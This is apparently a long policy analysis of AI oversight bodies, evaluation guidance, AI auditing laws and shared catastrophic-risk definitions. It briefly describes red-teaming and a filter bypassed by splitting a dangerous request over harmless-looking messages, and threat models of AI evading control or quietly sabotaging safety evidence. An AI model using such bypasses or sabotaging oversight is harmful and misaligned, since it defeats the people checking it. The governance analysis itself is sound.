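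Another defence is that the three methods, though imperfect, may cover each other's gaps. The housing example partly supports this, because an ordinary security rule could have stopped what neither the provider nor the housing office foresaw, and the complaints procedure in the rights assessment lets applicants report the harm. Using all three methods is better than using one.

But the methods are less independent than they look. Article 27 requires a deployer to describe its use in line with the system's intended purpose and to consider the provider's information when identifying risks. In similar cases, the deployer may also rely on the provider's existing impact assessment. If the provider overlooked that its agent might write to strangers, the housing office will probably overlook it too. The results also go to different readers. The market surveillance authority receives the rights assessment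 and can demand the provider's file, while a security audit report normally goes only to the organization that paid for it.

The rights assessment may be the easiest of the three to improve, because the AI Office is taking comments on its draft until 15 January 2027 and has asked deployers to try it on their own systems. The AI Office built the draft around the list in Article 27(1), which has no question about what a system could do with its access beyond its assigned task. Such a question might have led the housing office to notice the email account.

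## How governments copied the UK AI Safety Institute

In 2023 and 2024, several governments each set up a small technical body to test advanced AI, and most called it an AI safety institute. The United Kingdom went first, and others followed so quickly that these institutes are the main candidate for mimetic isomorphism in AI oversight.

### The British design

Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to focus its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the British institute with its early followers. It found that the institutes in Britain,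 the United States and Japan were all technical bodies inside government, dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, and had no power to regulate. A government can usually create such a body without passing a law, and doing so avoids the political fights that come with regulating an important industry.

The British institute had no legal powers, so it had to ask developers for access to their models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that its place in government helped, because a company that refused might face stricter rules later. The institute tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, give expert-level advice on chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways people would struggle to control. It also tried to get past the models' safeguards. It published research and released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

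Companies and a few nonprofits, including METR and Apollo Research, had begun developing the tests in late 2022 and early 2023. Britain then brought that work inside a government, with about £100 million and dozens of researchers.

### The institutes that followed

Most of the table below comes from Araujo and colleagues, who described the field as of October 2024. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* adds the starting dates for Singapore and France, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* gives the American institute's legal origin. The entries for South Korea, Kenya and Australia come from CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* and later documents from the network itself. A dash means none of these sources gives a figure.

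| Jurisdiction | Start | Legal or institutional basis | Published money or staff | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Part of the science department | About £100 million at first; dozens of researchers | Testing, research, international coordination |
| United States | November 2023 | Presidential order of 2023, since repealed; part of NIST, the standards agency | $10 million a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Testing by voluntary agreement, guidelines |
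| Japan | February 2024 | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards; no research and development of its own |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluation |
| Canada | Funding announced April 2024 | Government institute | C$50 million | Evaluation, guidance on reporting |
| Singapore | June 2022; became the safety institute in May 2024 | Existing Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up in 2022 | Testing, safe design, checking where content comes from |
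| France | July 2024 | Two public bodies, for computer science and for measurement | — | New evaluations and testing campaigns |
| South Korea | Network member from November 2024 | Government institute | — | Joint work on evaluation |
| Kenya | Network member from November 2024 | Government representation | — | Joint work on evaluation |
| Australia | Network member from November 2024; institute active by July 2026 | Government institute | — | Joint tests and guidance |
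| India | Institute under discussion in June 2024 | Not a network member | — | — |
| China | AI Safety Network active by September 2024 | Group of Chinese organizations with little government involvement | — | Unclear |

The EU and Singapore are weak examples of copying. The EU began designing its institution in 2021, two years before Britain set up its taskforce, and gave it the power to regulate. Singapore's centre also predates the taskforce, although the government later gave it the same title as the British institute and a stronger focus on safety.

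### Copying or coordination

Araujo and colleagues say that the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, but leave open why governments wanted such bodies. Timing is the best evidence of imitation. The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada promised money in April. But the British test results that Araujo and colleagues cite came out in May 2024, and by October no other institute had published anything comparable. The early followers therefore chose this model before there was much public evidence of what it could achieve.

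The governments may each have concluded independently that they needed people who could test AI. That would explain the testing quite well, but not why they gave their institutes the same name, which has no effect on the quality of a test. The institutes' lack of regulatory power is weaker evidence of copying than the shared name, since any government in a hurry might prefer a body that needs no legislation.

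Coordination is a more serious rival explanation, because Britain promoted its model openly. It started the series of summits at which other countries announced their institutes. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), an essay on whether India needed one, reports that more than twenty countries at the Seoul summit in May 2024 affirmed that the institutes had a role in international cooperation. A country that wants to compare test results with Britain needs a body that the British can contact, and a familiar name makes that body easier to find. Britain is still promoting its institute, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street press release of 30 November 2026.

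Governments could cooperate without copying the UK institute's whole design. The international network admitted the EU AI Office, which is a regulator, and Singapore's older centre. So the wish to cooperate explains why a government would name a counterpart, but it explains much less well why Japan or Canada would choose a separate safety institute. Imitation probably shaped that choice, as did low cost and speed.

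Shared professional backgrounds may also have made the institutes alike. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on having AI systems debate each other. Researchers from the same small field would probably have designed similar tests even if their governments had never communicated.

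Governments that followed the British design also adopted its narrow focus. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worried the institutes neglected fairness and bias. The narrow focus is defensible in a country where other agencies deal with those problems, and Araujo and colleagues think a specialised body works better than one responsible for everything. But a government without such agencies that copied the institute would have no body dealing with fairness and bias.

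### The international network

Technical experts from nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Their governments had agreed in Seoul to promote "complementarity and interoperability", meaning that institutes should divide the work and be able to use each other's results. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Seoul text set no specific goals or mechanisms.

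The members have since run tests together. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise, published in July 2025, that tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the purpose as building better, shared ways to test agents. This is a fairly pure case of coordination, since the participants were working out a method together. But in early 2026 the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, reported that members agreed on the need to evaluate whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not agreed on how to do it.

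After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed the same. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a return to the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the Network.

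### The first shared guidance

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first common guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests on language models and use software, often another language model, to mark the answers.

An evaluator should first write down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. It should then survey the public tests and check whether each one measures that ability, whether the best models already score too high for it to tell them apart, and whether the questions may have leaked into training data. When comparing models, it should mark their answers the same way. It can word the questions differently for each model, because a prompt that suits one can make another look weaker than it is.

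This freedom means evaluators can inflate a score by accident. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate groups. With a test of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to try out the model, 150 to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 46 only once, for the score it reports. The evaluator should also keep full records, repeat questions to measure chance variation, and read transcripts for signs that the model found the answers online or recognised that it was being tested.

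Most of this is ordinary good science, and the Network gives reasons for it, which is evidence against blind imitation. The members also warn that one shared method, automatic marking, creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score, which could narrow what evaluators look at. They ask evaluators to check a sample against human judgement.

One piece of advice could spread errors, though. To catch a model that is running badly, evaluators should check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences. This will find many technical faults, but if the developer and the evaluator make the same mistake, their scores will match and nobody will have a reason to investigate.

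The guidance doesn't cover writing new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming, AI agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also excludes propensity, the likelihood that a model will behave in a certain way, which was what mattered in the housing office example. The Network lists these omissions and points to other work on several of them, so they are not shared blind spots. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guidance will emphasize agents. Until then, a new evaluator who relies only on the Network's guidance will get the most help with the tests that are easiest to automate.

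Although other governments copied the form of Britain's institute, much of their first common method came from the United States. The guidance draws mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated testing, and refers readers to it for more detail at almost every stage. NIST (2026) had already noted that the consensus emerging from San Diego reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, and promised that the centre would continue to advocate US interests in the Network.

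### New names and different remits

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The word "security" fit much of its existing work, since cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse had been among its first subjects. The institute also kept its older concern about control, and by November 2026 it was briefing the prime minister on AI that might improve itself with little or no human involvement.

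In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as largely unchanged. It would still test models by voluntary agreement and help industry write voluntary standards. But its tasks now included assessing "adversary" AI systems, resisting foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The 2024 plans that Araujo and colleagues quote mention none of these tasks.

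The next change was only in vocabulary. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now the new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeat CAISI's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

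Yet the centre's work was changing even though its list of tasks was not. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics could alter or mute its findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring it more influence and money. In August 2026, the White House finished the voluntary framework under which the government tests new models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

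CAISI, the American body, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million.

### Which functions the institutes perform

Publishing test results was central to the British design and has proved the hardest part to copy. In August 2026, Congress noted the absence of CAISSI's reports on how safely particular systems performed, which outsiders would need to check the centre's judgement. NIST has still issued guidance under the centre's new name on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The centre also helped Scale AI build a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tried it on about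 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Japan adopted the AI Safety Institute name but announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and planned to use other institutes' research instead. Because Japan never claimed to do this research, the arrangement isn't decoupling, and Japan did help lead the joint test of agents. But a Japanese assessment built on a British test will share that test's omissions.

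Of the institute's functions, writing guidance has spread most easily. In 2026 Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when time and money are short. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists the EU AI Office's safety unit as another author in the series. Writing guidance requires some expertise but no access to unreleased models, so an institute can take a full part in the Network without ever having tested a model before its release.

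## The growth of an AI auditing profession

Most of the evaluators the institutes write guidance for need no licence, and no professional body can expel them for bad work. That is starting to change. Professional associations now sell certificates in AI governance and AI auditing, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws about who may audit AI developers and what an audit must contain. An auditing profession would exert normative pressure, the kind that comes from shared training.

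### How a profession makes judgments alike

A trainee auditor learns which documents to ask for, which gaps count as serious and which she can ignore. After a few years, these judgments no longer feel like choices. Examinations strengthen the habit, since candidates pass by giving the answers examiners expect. Codes of conduct add common rules on independence and confidentiality. Accreditation puts similar pressure on certifying firms, because a recognised body checks them against a written standard and can withdraw its approval.

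Liability gives auditors a financial reason to conform. When a client sues an auditor for negligence, courts generally ask what a competent member of the profession would have done. An auditor who missed a danger while using the usual checklist can call colleagues to testify that they would have missed it too, but one who missed it after replacing half the checklist with her own tests has to defend each of them, even if they were better on average.

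Common training also helps clients compare reports and avoid the worst auditors, but any gaps in it can become blind spots that auditors share.

### Certificates, accreditation and plans

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Candidates must know the main laws and standards and how an organization should govern the development and use of AI. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised auditing qualification. Its examination covers AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit techniques. Both associations use multiple-choice examinations, so a candidate can pass without having tried to make a model misbehave. The syllabuses may also date quickly. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier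 AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It adds AI requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their audit teams must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. But the certificate concerns the client's management system, so a certifier can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 without judging whether the client's model is dangerous.

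The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, possibly followed by certification or registration of individual professionals. The government would convene a consortium to decide what an auditor must know.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, advocates much deeper audits of the most advanced AI developers. In January 2026 it proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a short review with limited access to checks rigorous enough for rival states that expect to be deceived. Auditors would need expertise in AI, security and auditing, and access to information that developers do not publish. The levels show how much confidence an audit deserves, which none of the certificates does. But the institute does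 not conduct audits itself, and it has no power to license auditors or make developers admit them.

### The laws that create demand

Illinois has created the firmest demand for auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act otherwise generally follows the California and New York laws, which do not require an audit.

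The Act does not name a certificate or examination for auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants call their rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has no settled equivalent. Whichever body writes the first widely respected standard will therefore strongly influence what the Illinois law means in practice.

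Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. Her report must explain her methods, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe any material departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

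California regulates AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Starting 1 January 2029, the registry law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) bars unregistered people from selling or carrying out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. "State law" presumably means California's, so an audit done only for Illinois may fall outside the registry. To register, an auditor must submit any certifications it has and a written procedure that cites the standards it uses, but it does not have to pass a test.

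The registry law also sets independence rules. For example, an auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who, in the past twelve months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final law forbids this only while they are working on it.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and, provided they cover the required subjects, on the contents of reports. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, the accountancy board investigates. This arrangement is normative isomorphism written into a statute, because an established profession brings its habits into a new field and the state accepts them as sufficient. Accountants have the advantage of long experience with conflicts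 of interest, but their standards were not written with deceptive software in mind.

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill premature at a hearing because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality. The criticism is fair, since the registry could list good and bad auditors side by side. But the lack of an agreed standard also leaves room for different methods, and a mandatory standard could have locked in the profession's omissions before anyone had much experience of AI audits.

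The companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which should preserve some variety. But the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where feasible and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

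An early draft might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This gives developers less reason to seek the easiest audit, though they would still want to show a jury that they had passed one.

The last source of demand is the White House accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for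 what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the auditors' clients may write the criteria the auditors use.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but it is a good question.

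### Auditing a procedure and auditing its result

An auditor can check whether a developer follows a procedure or whether the procedure works. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to use a filter to stop users from getting help with biological weapons, and to test that filter monthly. The auditor has to determine whether the developer has this risk under control.

One auditor looks at the procedure and answers yes. She has confirmed that the filter was on in every release, found records of all twelve monthly tests, each signed by a manager, and interviewed the staff who ran them.

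Another auditor tests the result by sending 100 requests that ask for help openly, and the filter blocks 98. Then he sends 100 that spread the question over several harmless-looking messages, and the filter blocks 41. He answers no, because a patient user would get past it more often than not.

The accord's phrase "operating as intended" could support either answer. An auditor who takes the words literally can pass the filter if the engineers designed it to read one message at a time, but it fails if they intended it to keep dangerous help from users. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) uses almost the same phrase to describe what it sees as a broader shift, from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes operate as intended. That would be a real improvement, because an auditor who finds the filter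 switched off has caught the developer decoupling, though a filter that runs exactly as designed can still be inadequate.

Audits under the Illinois law mainly check procedure. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the auditor does not have to say whether they are sensible. The auditor's right to see "materials" may not include running experiments on the model.

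However, Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer in the example had publicly claimed that its filter reliably stops such requests, the 59 that got through would be relevant to whether it complied. An ambitious auditor could use this clause to justify testing results, although the Act doesn't clearly require her to.

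Auditors have practical reasons to prefer checking procedures. Procedures cost less to check, they leave a paper trail, and a second auditor will usually reach the same answer. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often come to examine an organization's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control. Auditors in a young profession have good reason to do the same if they want to look consistent.

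### Do auditors of the same system agree?

Few AI developers have had even one deep audit, let alone several of the same system, so evidence on how much auditors agree has to come from older kinds of auditing. In *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgements* (1974), Robert Ashton asked 63 auditors to rate the controls in invented payroll cases. Their ratings had a fairly high average correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the auditors were reading the same short descriptions, and the study could not show whether their shared judgments were correct.

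*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors' readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, but when the researchers had emissions measured again, they were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and their factories polluted less.

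In Gujarat, agreement among auditors mostly showed that they had the same incentive. Illinois has removed part of that incentive by banning fees that depend on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another next year. The audit provisions in Illinois and California also don't provide for repeating a sample of the audits. If every Illinois report in 2028 finds substantial compliance, this will be weak evidence that the developers are safe.

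### What an independent auditor might find

There is also a serious case that a profession would widen what overseers look for. A good auditor with free access investigates whatever looks odd, while a regulator with a checklist can stop at the end of the list. Training can help. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed thousands of inspections of factory working conditions and found that better-trained auditors reported more violations. Those auditors were working from a code of known violations, though, so the study is stronger evidence that training makes auditors thorough than that it helps them find new kinds of problems.

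Some AI developers say they want outside assessors to find unexpected failures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI told assessors in November 2026 that they could see source code, training data and unfinished models, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". One assessor will look for omissions in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which a compliance audit does not do. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

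A profession whose members have varied backgrounds would probably find more problems than a uniform one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. People from one network may all worry about the same dangers, though such ties don't make their findings wrong. Accountants have a different network and different habits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names both specialist nonprofits and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, which could help if each is free to choose its own questions.

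Auditors also need a way to report serious problems outside the company they audit. An American financial auditor who finds a serious illegal act must take it to the securities regulator if the company's board neither deals with it nor reports it. The Illinois and California audit provisions impose no comparable duty on AI auditors. An Illinois auditor who discovers a danger outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk may describe it in the audit report, but the report goes to the developer, which can redact it to protect trade secrets or security before anyone else reads it.

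## The common list of catastrophic risks and capability thresholds

Illinois, like California and New York, built its law around a definition of catastrophic risk. That definition decides which dangers a developer must write about and an auditor must look for. Most overseers now work from roughly the same list of such dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, usually shortened to CBRN
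- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- AI that automates AI research
- manipulation of people on a large scale.

A danger on the list usually gets tests, thresholds and published reports. A danger left off it may get attention elsewhere, but nobody has to set a threshold for it.

### How alike the lists are

The EU's list is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk" in *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The developers' lists below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025).

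| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | All four types, including accidents | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Humans unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Part of loss of control | "Strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs |
| California and New York laws | "Expert-level assistance" with any of the four | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight | A model evading its developer or user | Not named | Not named |
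| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological only | No threshold | Sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily | Own threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | All four named; tiers describe chemical and biological threats | Three tiers | EU and California wording combined; tiers mostly exploratory | Part of loss of control | Named, but no tiers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | All four types | Own threshold | Exploratory thresholds | Own threshold | Exploratory threshold |
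| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological only | Own threshold | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Only chemical and biological weapons appear in every row. The acronym CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covers more than some developers assess. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI rules, records a CBRN threshold in Anthropic's policy of October 2024. The current policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI keeps the full acronym but builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, because it thinks nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

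"Cyberattack" also has two meanings. If a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware that shuts down hospitals, that is plainly the kind of harm the EU Code is meant to address. The California definition probably doesn't cover it, because the relevant clause is limited to attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and the gang was directing this one. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written soon after the law passed, calls the California category "autonomous crime", which is a better name. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names cyberattacks alongside biological weapons and loss of control when introducing his legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer can therefore worry about a danger without setting a threshold for it.

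The definitions of loss of control differ most. Anthropic's main near-term worry is an AI system inside an AI company that quietly distorts the evidence used to judge its successor's safety. Under the EU wording, this could count as loss of control as soon as people can no longer reliably direct the model. Under California's, it would count only if the model's escape from control risked contributing to a disaster above a set size.

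California and New York law define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives 50 "fatalities" as an example and leaves out injuries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the older document that guides its internal decisions, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents. A chemical release that killed 60 people would meet both states' definition of a catastrophe but fall far short of the threshold in either company's own policy.

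### How the list spread

In 2023 the evaluator METR proposed that developers write "responsible scaling policies", and OpenAI still credits it with the idea. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the ability of models to act on their own. A year after publishing its first version, Anthropic wrote in its policy's history that it had hoped to offer "an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from" (Anthropic, 2026).

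This was mimetic pressure, helped by the small professional network described earlier. Nobody had shown that thresholds prevent disasters. Part of the list was probably discovered independently, though, because arms control specialists had worried about biological weapons for decades before anyone wrote an AI framework.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at the Seoul summit in May 2024, established an expectation that AI companies would publish safety frameworks, as a few already had. Each company promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies could choose which risks to cover, but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU suggested help with chemical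 or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Companies were free to refuse, so this was mainly coordination. But a company without a framework now had nine months to write one and a few respected examples to work from. Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit.

METR then made copying easier. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in 2024, compared the existing frameworks and by March 2025 covered twelve companies. Critics can use the comparison to see quickly what a company has left out, and anyone drafting a new framework can use it as a checklist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published guidance on what frameworks should contain. OpenAI names the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use to identify risks. The pressure at this stage was mostly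 normative, because it came from specialists advising one another on good practice.

Legal rules came last and incorporated much of what developers were already doing. Signatories to the EU Code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), and the state of the art is largely whatever the leading developers do. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. These rules are coercive for the companies, although they partly hold the leading developers to their own practices, as happened with Meyer and Rowan's carmakers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code might indicate the norms that shape expectations worldwide.

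The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows the law's influence. It defines CBRN risk in nearly the same words as the EU Code, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Its definition of lost control begins with the Code's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, and ends with California's list of crimes, covering conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. An engineer defining lost control from scratch would be unlikely to choose those four offences. OpenAI doesn't hide that the document exists to satisfy both laws.

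OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and says the new document explains how that approach meets legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. A company can have two documents without decoupling, as long as both describe what staff do. But a regulator who reads only the compliance document may learn more about the law's vocabulary than about how the company makes decisions.

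### How New York came to use California's definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, so its drafters could not have copied their original definition from the enacted California law. That version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

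Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, California's text replaced much of the original, but several important New York provisions remain. A dedicated oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services helps set the final law apart.

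New York broadened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. It lowered the threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and made a model's evasion of control a separate ground. But it replaced the general reference to crimes with cyberattacks and California's four named offences. If an AI agent recklessly caused many deaths, that might have counted as manslaughter, which the old text would have covered. Manslaughter isn't on the new list, so the case would have to qualify in some other way.

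The number 50 suggests copying, since nothing about the danger makes it the natural place to draw a line. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 also used 100. If New York had kept its own figure, the two states would have had different thresholds only because their legislators had bargained separately.

Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the copying, because New York already had a definition. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Developers had an obvious interest in writing one framework for both states. The result is partly coordination, which lowers compliance costs, and partly pressure from the companies the law regulates. DiMaggio and Powell wrote mostly about states coercing organizations,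 but here much of the pressure came from companies and was directed at the state.

### A biological threshold at two developers

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model must receive stronger safeguards or be withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI have biological thresholds that sound almost interchangeable. Each company has a lower threshold concerned with amateurs and known weapons, and a higher one concerned mainly with new weapons.

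Anthropic's lower threshold applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's applies to a model that gives such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

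A model might be able to teach a biology graduate to grow a known pathogen but give useless advice on spreading it. It would cross OpenAI's threshold if its help went well beyond the tools of 2021. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying the pathogen. Most models that met Anthropic's threshold, however, would also meet OpenAI's.

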